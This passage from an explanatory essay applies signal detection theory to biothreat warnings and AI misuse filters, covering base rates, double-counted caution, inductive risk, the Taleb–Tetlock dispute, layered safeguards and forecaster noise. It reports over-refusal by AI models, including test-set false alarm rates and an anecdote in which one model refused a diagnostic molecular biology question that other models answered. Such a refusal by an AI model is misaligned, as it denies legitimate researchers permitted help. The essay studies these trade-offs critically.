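None of these five studies measures how many real biology requests are harmful, but the share must be very small, because students, doctors and scientists use AI models every day and few people want to make a biological weapon. The test sets contain a much larger share of harmful requests. In *BioTIER*, a model should refuse 73% of the prompts, so about 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals there were correct. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the same error rates would make about 1 refusal in 25,000 correct.

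The next table shows how much the false alarm rate matters at that base rate. It assumes a million biology requests, of which ten are harmful (an invented figure), and a filter that refuses 90% of the harmful ones.

| False alarm rate | d′ | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Chance that a refused request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 9 | 200,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
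| 3% | 3.2 | 9 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 5.5 | 9 | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

The first two false alarm rates are similar to Fable 5's on research abstracts and Grok 4.20's on benign protein tasks. Real traffic would contain many easier questions, so a filter's overall rate could be much lower than on either test.

A low predictive value is more acceptable here than in a sensor network, because refusing a question does much less harm than closing a station. At a false alarm rate of 3%, the refusals are worthwhile if answering a harmful request is, on average, more than 3,300 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. That average has to include the many harmful requests that would never lead to an attack.

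*BioTIER* found false alarms mainly on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, so a filter that refused only 0.1% of all biology requests could still refuse a large share of a virologist's requests. An average over all users would not show this effect on the people who develop vaccines and respond to outbreaks.

Checking that a filter has a low false alarm rate takes a large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no refusals, or about 300,000 for a rate below 0.001%. *RefusalBench* has 47 benign prompts and *BioTIER* has 144 harmless ones. Developers could use their own traffic instead, because nearly every request in it is legitimate. Estimating the hit rate from the same traffic would be much harder, because they would first have to find the few harmful requests that the filter had let through.

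## Whether unequal costs should change the estimate or only the threshold

An official deciding whether to close a station and a developer deciding how much a filter should refuse both fear a miss far more than a false alarm. The formula for the best criterion accounts for this by lowering the alarm threshold as the cost of a miss rises relative to that of a false alarm. People often also raise their estimate of the threat's probability, reasoning that it is safer to treat a terrible outcome as more likely, but this counts the same harm twice.

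### Why costs stay out of the probability

Bayes' rule combines the base-rate odds with the likelihood ratio, and neither includes a cost. A test that reacts to 90% of anthrax samples and 1% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 90, whether the powder came from an office of five people or five thousand. The size of the office affects the threshold at which officials should act on the result.

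Scoring rules can encourage forecasters to keep the two apart. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, a property that *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) defines for forecasts of whole distributions. The Brier score is proper. If an analyst believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is

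p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when r equals p.

Suppose an agency decides that misses are worse than false alarms and multiplies the penalty on an analyst's forecast by 1,000 whenever the threat turns out to be real. An analyst who believes the probability is p then does best by reporting 1,000p/(1,000p + 1 − p), so one who believes it is 0.02% does best by reporting 17%. An official who took the 17% at face value and applied a cost ratio of 1,000 would be acting as if the ratio were a million.

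Proper scoring rules still differ in how heavily they penalize overstatement and understatement. If the true probability is 0.02%, the Brier score penalizes a tenfold overstatement 100 times as much as a tenfold understatement. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is only about five, and a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. An agency that fears complacency might reasonably choose the logarithmic score, though the best report under either rule is still 0.02%.

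### A margin of safety applied twice

Suppose that closing a station when there is no attack costs $2 million and that missing an attack costs $2 billion, or 200 lives at $10 million each. The cost ratio is 1,000, so the station should close only if the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. The evidence supports a probability of 0.02%, so the station should stay open. But the assessor, thinking of the 200 lives, multiplies the estimate by ten and reports 0.2%. The official compares this with the 0.1% threshold and closes the station.

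Closing the station has an expected cost of about $2 million, compared with $400,000 for leaving it open. Over 10,000 such alarms, about two would be real, so closing the station every time would cost $20 billion and prevent $4 billion of harm. The combined effect of the assessor's and the official's decisions is to close the station whenever the evidence supports a probability above 0.01% that the alarm is real. That would be right only if ignoring a real alarm cost 10,000 times as much as closing the station, which neither of them believes.

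The honest estimate of 0.02% can still justify action. If retesting the sample has a cost ratio of 10,000, as in the earlier example of several responses, its action threshold is 0.01%, so the laboratory should retest it.

Inflation also compounds as a warning passes up an organization. If a laboratory, an analyst and a department head each triple the estimate to be safe, 0.02% becomes 0.54%. An official who suspects this might divide the estimate by a guessed factor, which would make an honest assessor's warning too weak. Inflation also makes the agency's track record harder to interpret. If events that it rates at 0.2% happen 0.02% of the time, nobody can tell whether its analysts misread the evidence or raised their estimates out of caution.

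One way to detect the double count is to ask whether the probability estimate would change if false alarms became more or less harmful. The estimate should stay the same, because the harm from closing a station has no bearing on whether somebody released anthrax.

In the experiments, people shifted their thresholds too little when the costs were unequal. If this makes officials too reluctant to act, an inflated estimate might push them closer to the right decision. That works only if the assessor knows how far short each official falls and the official doesn't know the estimate is inflated. Giving the official the calculated threshold would be simpler and would leave the estimate usable for other decisions.

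### Value judgements inside the evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether anyone can state a probability without first making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Because no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

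Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. The evidence may justify a vet giving it to pet monkeys but not a doctor giving it to children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Even the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

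An inflated estimate has the same problem as Jeffrey's verdict on the vaccine. The assessor who reports 0.2% has chosen a margin for the decision about closing the station, but a hospital may use the same number to decide whether to check its antibiotic stocks.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and that this acceptance also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his position had serious difficulties: it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, it would be hard to apply, and it doesn't match physics textbooks, which list laws without probabilities. He thought these problems might show that his own view was wrong, but not that Rudner's was right.

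*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) strengthens the objection by examining what happens before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin in rats that regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists using newly clarified categories still disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote.

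A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will rarely report a false tumour but will miss real ones, which makes dioxin look safer and may loosen regulation. One who treats them all as cancerous makes the opposite error. Concealing which rats received dioxin would not fully solve this, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most borderline cases came from those rats. Douglas concludes that scientists who can foresee the harm from such errors have a duty to weigh it.

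The pathologist's rule for borderline slides helps determine what the evidence is. A BioWatch laboratory makes a similar choice when it decides whether a very late PCR result counts as positive. If the laboratory leans towards "positive" because attacks are terrible, and the city then sets a lower threshold for action for the same reason, they count the harm twice.

The laboratory can avoid much of this by reporting the score, or by giving borderline results their own category and likelihood ratio. If 10% of real samples and 5% of harmless ones give borderline results, a borderline result doubles the odds that the sample is real, and nobody has to decide whether to call it positive. Douglas accepts that, given a set of background assumptions, values have no role in whether evidence supports a hypothesis, and this remedy is consistent with that point.

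However, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that a probability is itself a claim that could be wrong. The analyst must decide which models to run, which data to trust and when to stop looking for sources of error, and no formal method settles all of these questions. The analyst must also decide how much to hedge, since hedging makes an estimate more reliable but less informative. Hicks, Magnus and Wright think scientists should draw the values that guide these choices from the public or its representatives instead of imposing their own.

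This is a good reason to doubt that any estimate is entirely free of values, but it does not justify multiplying by ten. An analyst can show officials the estimate under each reasonable model and the resulting range. High stakes may justify checking more models, which may move the estimate up or down, but they are not a reason to move it in either direction beforehand.

Jeffrey's discussion of minimax, a different decision rule, explains why inflating the estimate seems prudent. Under minimax, people choose the action whose worst expected loss is smallest, without assigning probabilities to the hypotheses. According to Jeffrey, anyone who follows this rule acts as if this were the worst of all possible worlds, where the hypotheses have whatever probabilities would do the most harm. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes sensible but said that nobody had explained when.

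An attacker, unlike nature, may choose a weapon for the harm it does. A group that wants mass casualties may prefer a pathogen that spreads from person to person, so severity can legitimately raise the estimate for that pathogen because it is evidence about the group's intentions. The estimate still does not depend on the cost of closing a station. Severity can also lower the estimate if the most harmful agents are harder to make.

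### Why the best single number may be too high on purpose

Statisticians often recommend estimates deliberately above or below the most likely value, which might seem to support inflating the estimate. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, explains that a predictor first works out a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, then chooses the number with the lowest expected loss. If overestimates and underestimates do different amounts of harm, that number shifts towards the less harmful error.

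Suppose a health department expects about 1,000 people to need antibiotics after a release, with a standard deviation of 300, and each missing course costs nine times as much as each unused one. When the loss rises in proportion to the size of the error, the best number is a quantile of the distribution, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) notes for call-centre staffing. Here it is the 90% quantile, because 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9, so the department should order about 1,384 courses.

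The 1,384 is an order size. The department still expects 1,000 people to need treatment and thinks there is a 10% chance that more than 1,384 will. If it sent 1,384 to the purchasing office as a forecast, and the office added its own margin for the same nine-to-one cost ratio, the order would be about 1,769. That order would be right only if a missing course cost roughly 190 times as much as an unused one.

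Other loss functions give other shifts. With LINEX loss, errors in one direction become exponentially more costly while those in the other grow only roughly in proportion. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) gives the best estimate, derived by Zellner in 1986, as

estimate = −(1/λ) × ln E[exp(−λY)]

where Y is the unknown quantity, E is its average over the distribution, and λ sets the direction and strength of the asymmetry. When Y follows a bell curve, this simplifies to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. With λ at −0.005, which makes shortages the worse error, the department would order 1,225 courses. If better information halved the standard deviation to 150, the order would fall to about 1,056. The margin therefore depends on the uncertainty as well as the costs, so it cannot be a fixed multiple that assessors add to everything.

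Cressie also warns against reusing such a number for a different question. For example, the best prediction of a quantity's square is generally not the square of its best prediction. A department deciding how many nurses to call in should go back to the distribution, because starting from 1,384 would carry the cost of antibiotics into a decision about staff.

For a yes-or-no threat, the corresponding choice is whether to raise the alarm. In the station example, the cost ratio has already set the probability above which it is better for the official to act. The estimated probability stays at 0.02% throughout.

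### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Another argument for caution is that we know little about the worst epidemics. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. The average death toll of past epidemics is therefore a poor guide to the true average, because the events that determine it may not have happened yet. For risks that multiply and threaten whole systems, they want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk. They compare waiting for better data to staying on a plane despite doubts about the pilot's skill.

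They also described as a "masquerade" the work on superforecasters by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments score forecasts against whether events happen. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in 2022 in *False Dichotomy Alert*, using signal detection theory. They argue that analysts should make the probabilities accurate, which raises the ROC curve, and policymakers should choose the point on it. They give rough d′ values of 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters on tournament-style questions. To catch half of the real events, superforecasters would raise false alarms on 16% of the non-events and ordinary forecasters on 31%. A policymaker worried about catastrophe could move along the superforecasters' curve to catch 99% of real events, with false alarms on 90% of non-events. In this account, Taleb's programme concerns how far to move along the curve.

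In their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) say that the probability of crossing a threshold is the wrong quantity. Let P be the probability that an epidemic kills more than K people. The expected deaths from such epidemics are K × P plus the expected deaths beyond K. When the distribution of deaths has fat tails, the second term can be much larger than the first.

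The next table illustrates this with the 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, the median in the surveys described earlier. It assumes that deaths above 100,000 follow a power law, with the chance of exceeding any number proportional to that number raised to the power −α, and that total deaths cannot exceed the world population of about 8 billion.

| Tail index α | Chance that such an epidemic kills more than 10 million | Expected deaths a year |
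|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 600 |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 2,300 |
| 1 | 1% | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 169,000 |

The probability is 0.3% in every row, but expected deaths differ by a factor of about 280. Taleb and his co-authors put α for pandemics well below 1, where average deaths would be infinite without a cap. Two forecasters could agree on the 0.3% and still disagree widely about how much a country should spend on prevention.

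This objection is correct about harm, but the harm belongs in the cost ratio. If a warning prevents the same share of deaths in every row, a miss does about 280 times as much harm in the bottom row as in the top one. An action threshold that is already small falls by about the same factor. Raising the 0.3% as well would count the fat tail twice.

Unlike unequal costs, uncertainty about the probability can change the estimate. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that accounting for possible errors in a small probability raises the estimate. Suppose the assessor at the station trusts the model behind the 0.02% figure but sees a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1%. The estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.12%, which is above the action threshold, so the station should close. This raises the estimate nearly sixfold,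 but it passes the earlier check because the increase would be the same if false alarms did no harm. The assessor also has to defend the 10% and the 1%, whereas nobody can check a multiplier for the stakes.

Taleb's book also suggests that people who appear to overestimate rare dangers such as floods and botulism may be letting severity raise their probability estimates. If so, the probabilities experts give in surveys on biological attacks may be somewhat inflated too, which is a reason to ask about probability and harm in separate questions.

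Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also challenge signal detection theory itself, arguing that when distributions have very fat tails, past data give misleading estimates of an alarm system's performance, including its hits and false alarms. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that the area under the ROC curve becomes unstable and eventually meaningless in such conditions, and point to alternative measures designed for extreme events. The problem is greatest for systems that predict how large an event will be, and smaller for an assay, whose false alarm rate on harmless filters does not depend on how many people the next epidemic will kill.

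Tetlock and his co-authors also admit that the tournaments used questions about events to which experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, and that the benefit of their training may shrink towards zero for rarer events. Nobody knows how rare events must be for that to happen. Their better argument is that the precautionary rule also depends on judging probability. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo limit the rule to systemic, multiplicative threats and allow that some claims of risk are frivolous, but someone must judge a claim improbable to dismiss it as frivolous. Without such a judgement, anyone could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator by describing a frightening scenario.

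The 2023 rejoinder asks what practical difference it would make to refine the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. The refinement matters only if an action threshold lies between the two numbers, and usually none will. Tetlock and his co-authors offer a more favourable example, asking what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If stockpiling masks is worthwhile above 5%, that increase would justify doing it.

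### Spending more on evidence when more is at stake

High stakes should affect how hard an organization looks for evidence, but not how it interprets the evidence it has. Cressie describes the "value of information" as the expected value with an extra set of data minus the expected value without it. The station can use the same calculation to set a budget for the retest.

If the probability of an attack is 0.02% and a miss costs $2 billion, leaving the station open has an expected cost of $400,000. A perfect and immediate test would remove that cost, so it is worth up to $400,000. Suppose the real retest detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.09% of harmless samples. Officials who followed it would still face an expected cost of $40,000 from misses and about $1,800 from needless closures, so the retest is worth about $358,000. If a miss cost a tenth as much, the retest would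 be worth about $34,000.

Delay reduces the value of a retest. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo warn against postponing a decision on the grounds that waiting will bring more knowledge. In the example, if treatment that starts after the retest prevents a third less harm, the delay costs $120,000 on average and the retest is worth about $238,000. The retest is still worthwhile here because an attack is improbable. If an attack were more probable, the same delay could make it better to act first and test afterwards.

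Better evidence can be expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. With 50 animals in each group, the study cannot detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in 100. A regulator who cares about an increase that small has to pay for a larger study or accept a result that provides little evidence about it.

### "Low risk", "High capability" and "cannot rule out"

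Many warnings use words instead of numbers, and a word can leave its criterion unstated. "Low risk" may mean that an attack is improbable, that it would do little harm, or that the speaker sees no need to act. At 0.02%, the risk after the station's alarm is low in the first sense but not the second. In the third sense, it is low enough to keep the station open but not to skip retesting the sample. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, partly on the ground that they must communicate results in a particular form. An adviser limited to "low", "medium" and "high" has to decide where the boundaries fall.

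The remedy is to report the probability and the threshold separately, as in "The probability is 0.02%. We retest at 0.01% and would close the station at 0.1%." Tetlock and Mellers similarly recommend that intelligence agencies use measures of accuracy that separate probability judgements from value judgements. A critic could then dispute the 0.02% or the 0.1% without guessing which of them caused the decision.

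AI developers face this problem when they classify models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic (2025) said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined that the model had passed the capability threshold requiring these protections, but that, unlike with earlier models, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

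OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. A model meets that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

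Both companies kept the claim about the model separate from the decision about safeguards. They openly lowered the amount of evidence they required, and neither said its model was dangerous to justify protecting it, which would have been the developer's equivalent of reporting 0.2%. But neither gave a probability. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and a reader who sees only the label "High" may take it as a finding that the model helps novices. If a government then adds its own margin, caution is again counted twice.

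"Cannot rule out" can also become a criterion that every model meets. Someone who put the chance that AI doubles success at 50% before the novice trial described earlier would still put it at 28% afterward. A developer who requires the danger to be ruled out would have to apply the safeguards after that trial, and after almost any other trial of that size. The rating would then reflect the weakness of the test more than the model. Applying the safeguards may still be the right decision if they impose little burden.

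In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because substantial help to a capable group may still fall short of what the threshold describes. A reader who heard only that the model was below the threshold might wrongly conclude that it offered little help.

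A developer could go further and state, for example, that it puts the chance that a model doubles novices' success at 30% and applies safeguards above 5%. A new trial might then reduce the 30% without reopening the argument about how much risk is acceptable. If a better filter refused fewer legitimate requests, the developer could lower the 5% without claiming to have learned anything new about the danger.

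## What raises sensitivity

Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time requires better evidence. One way to get it is to combine several sources.

### Combining sources whose errors differ

Suppose a city has four ways of noticing a biological attack, each with a d′ of 1, and officials add up the four scores. The gaps between the threat and harmless averages add, so the total gap is 4. The random errors partly cancel, because only their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is √4, or 2. The combined d′ is therefore 4/2 = 2. The general formula for independent sources is

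combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

To reach this figure with unequal sources, officials must weight each score by its source's d′. Adding a weak source (d′ = 0.5) to a good one (d′ = 2) gives a combined d′ of 2.06 with these weights. Equal weights give 1.77, which is worse than using the good source alone.

The formula fails when the sources make the same mistakes. If n sources have the same d′ and their scores have a correlation of r among cases of the same kind, then

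combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The table shows the combined d′ when each source has a d′ of 1.

| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.19 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

When the correlation between sources is 0.5, adding more sources cannot raise d′ above 1.41. Sixteen sources with a correlation of 0.2 give the same d′ as four independent ones.

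Air sensors, clinics and wastewater sequencing make a promising combination because their false alarms have different causes. A harmless soil bacterium can set off an air sensor without making anyone ill, and a bad influenza season fills clinics without leaving anthrax DNA on air filters. In a hypothetical example, the sensors have a d′ of 2 for detecting an attack, and clinic reports and wastewater each have a d′ of 1.5. If all three were independent, the combined d′ would be 2.9. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the hit rate would rise from 14% with sensors alone to 43%.

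Clinic and wastewater readings are probably not independent, since a winter with a lot of illness raises both. If their correlation is 0.5, the combined d′ falls to 2.6 and the hit rate to 33%. BioWatch takes 12 to 36 hours to produce an alarm, and clinics have nothing to report until people fall ill, so the gain in sensitivity may come too late to help some patients. Wastewater carries what infected people shed, so it is better suited to detecting a spreading infection than a single release of anthrax.

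Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues have highly correlated errors. If five experts each have a d′ of 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining all five judgments gives a d′ of only 1.64. Combining one expert's judgment with an independent source that has a d′ of 1 gives 1.80. An official with a fixed budget should therefore often prefer a weaker source of a different kind to another expert of the same kind.

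Sensitivity also depends on how a group combines its opinions. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports experiments in which each member of a group of five or seven looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. The groups detected signals best under a simple majority rule and did worse as the required majority grew.

The standard model gives a similar result. Suppose five independent experts with a d′ of 1 each vote at the neutral cutoff.

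| Rule for raising the alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 83% | 17% | 1.87 | 0 |
| At least four of five | 51% | 3.4% | 1.85 | 0.9 |
| All five | 16% | 0.3% | 1.77 | 1.9 |

A stricter voting rule mostly moves the criterion, but it also lowers sensitivity slightly. Even the best voting rule gives a sensitivity below the 2.24 that the group would reach by adding its members' scores, because a vote discards how sure each member was. A committee that wants a strict criterion would do better to average its members' probabilities and compare the average with a strict threshold.

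### Testing the positives again

A laboratory rarely has the money to run its best test on everything. It can run a cheap test on every sample and a better one only on those that the cheap test flags. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the rates multiply:

hit rate = H₁ × H₂  
false alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

Suppose the screening test has a d′ of 2 and a loose cutoff, so that it flags 93% of pathogen samples and 31% of harmless ones. The confirmatory test has a d′ of 3, a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 2.3%. Together they catch 79% of pathogen samples and raise a false alarm on 0.7% of harmless ones, for a combined d′ of 3.2. At that false alarm rate, the confirmatory test run alone on every sample would catch only 71%. Screening first also saves work, since only about 3,100 of every 10,000 harmless samples need the expensive confirmatory test.

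Screening should have a loose cutoff because the confirmatory test can remove false alarms but can't recover a threat that the screening test missed.

The multiplication also assumes that whatever fooled the screening test will not fool the confirmatory one. Let s be the share of the screening test's false alarms whose cause will certainly mislead the confirmatory test too. Then

false alarm rate = F₁ × [s + (1 − s) × F₂]

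The next table starts from a screening assay that detects 95% of pathogen samples and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Each confirmatory test has the same two rates, and its misses are independent of the screening assay's.

| Procedure | s | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assay | | 95% | 1% | 4.0 |
| Same assay, run again | 90% | 90% | 0.9% | 3.7 |
| Different assay, some shared causes | 10% | 90% | 0.11% | 4.4 |
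| Different assay, no shared causes | 0% | 90% | 0.01% | 5.0 |

If most false alarms come from a harmless relative that carries the target DNA, running the same assay again will detect that DNA again. The repeat removes the few errors caused by a contaminated bench, but it also misses some real threats, so d′ falls. Even when only a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the false alarm rate after the repeat is 11 times what it would be if the errors were independent. BioWatch's newer *Francisella* assays were more useful than a repeat because they tested for a genetic difference between the pathogen and its relatives.

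The same arithmetic applies to AI misuse filters. Suppose a filter refuses 9 of 10 harmful requests and 30,000 of a million legitimate ones, and a slower reviewer then checks every refusal. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the correct refusals and 1% of the mistaken ones, the two together refuse about 8 of the harmful requests and 300 of the legitimate ones. But the reviewer reads the same text as the filter, and a virologist's question may look dangerous to both. If a tenth of the filter's mistaken refusals are of this kind and the reviewer upholds them all, the number of legitimate requests refused rises to about 3,300. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the text.

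### Who is asking

A filter that has only the text of a question can raise a false alarm because it lacks information about who is asking. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several AI models in September 2026 how a soap-like compound helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that sequencing can find the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and every other model in the comparison answered. This is one researcher's anecdote, but the refusal was a clear false alarm on a question about diagnosing infections. Anyone who knew who Quick was would have had little reason to refuse him.

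The two best answers, by Quick's own grading, came from open-weight models, which anyone can download, so refusing a question like this one would not have stopped an attacker either. That lowers the benefit of a hit, which is a separate reason for a stricter criterion on such questions.

Verification adds evidence about the person asking. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question about a pathogen mean harm, and that 90% of legitimate askers but only 1% of attackers can prove who they are and where they work. The likelihood ratio for harmful intent is then 0.01/0.90 for someone who passes the check and 0.99/0.10 for someone who doesn't. For the same question, the chance that the asker means harm is about 1 in 90,000 if they are verified and 1 in 100 if they are not.

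A developer who thinks that answering a harmful request is 3,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 3,000. At that threshold, the developer would refuse everyone who asked this question unless it could verify them, in which case it would answer 90% of the legitimate askers.

The weak point in this estimate is the assumption that only 1% of attackers could pass verification. The likely sender of the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a biodefence laboratory and would have passed any employment check. If 20% of attackers could pass, the chance that a verified person means harm would rise to 1 in 4,500, uncomfortably close to the threshold.

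OpenAI uses this kind of check to decide who can use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. It released the model in April 2026 to qualified business customers in the United States. Customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. On 29 May, OpenAI opened the model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defence against biological threats, as it announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. In October, OpenAI added a plan for academic laboratories, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind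 to academic research labs*.

A programme can admit new groups without improving its checks. When OpenAI admits academic laboratories, fewer legitimate scientists go without the model, but an attacker also has more kinds of institution to apply from. This loosens the criterion unless the vetting of universities is as good as the vetting of companies. There seem to be no public figures on how many impostors such checks stop or how many honest applicants they turn away. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-Rosalind, such as 0.751 on a bioinformatics benchmark against 0.732 for GPT-5.4, measure how well the model does biology, not how well the checks on its users work.

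Companies that make DNA to order have the same problem as AI developers. They can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens, but a vaccine laboratory may order the same sequence as an attacker. Suppose 200 orders match a sequence of concern and one of them comes from an attacker. If a check on the customer fails 90% of attackers and 2% of legitimate laboratories, a failed check raises the chance that the order is the attacker's from 0.5% to 18%. That justifies a telephone call, and perhaps a refusal. The Decoder reports that SecureDNA and Fourth Eon are using GPT-Rosalind to screen DNA orders, but it gives no error rates. The best evidence for customer screening is still indirect. In the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the risk fell when the experts were asked to assume mandatory screening, but they were also asked to assume better protected AI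 models.

The research organization RAND says no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. RAND recommends several layers, including restricted access, precursor screening and misuse detection. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, will also work on preventing misuse.

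Layers raise sensitivity less than their number suggests, because the same skilled attacker may get past all of them. If each of three layers stops half of all attackers and their failures are independent, 12.5% of attackers get through. Suppose instead that a fifth of attackers are skilled and pass each layer 90% of the time, while the rest pass 40% of the time. Each layer still stops half of attackers, but 20% get through all three, and about three quarters of those are skilled.

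Layers also add false alarms. If each wrongly stops 2% of scientists, three together stop about 6%. In this example, d′ rises from 2.1 with one layer to 2.4 with three. It would rise to 2.7 if the layers failed independently.

### Less noise in human judgement

Much of the evidence on improving people's judgement comes from a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Recruiting better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Statistical methods of combining the forecasts improved accuracy by 35% over a simple average.

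These percentages are not gains in d′. The winning method of combining forecasts pushes the average away from 50%, which improves calibration but not discrimination, and the same is true of the correction that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian analysts. There is clearer evidence of greater sensitivity among the "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants, whom the project placed in elite teams. They improved on discrimination, the area under the ROC curve, and calibration, and their results did not fall back towards the average the following year.

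*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits the forecasters' errors into three parts and illustrates them with a forecaster who must give the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in two tosses. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. One who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. One who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise.

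In signal detection terms, bias pushes all forecasts in the same direction, so it acts like a shift in the criterion. Information and noise determine d′. More information raises it by moving the average forecasts for events and non-events apart, and more noise lowers it by widening both distributions.

Removing all noise would have cut the forecasters' error by roughly 50%. Removing all bias would have cut it by about 25%, as would supplying all the missing information. The table shows how much each method reduced the comparison group's expected Brier score, and whether the reduction came from less noise, less bias or more information.

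| Method | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of other trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

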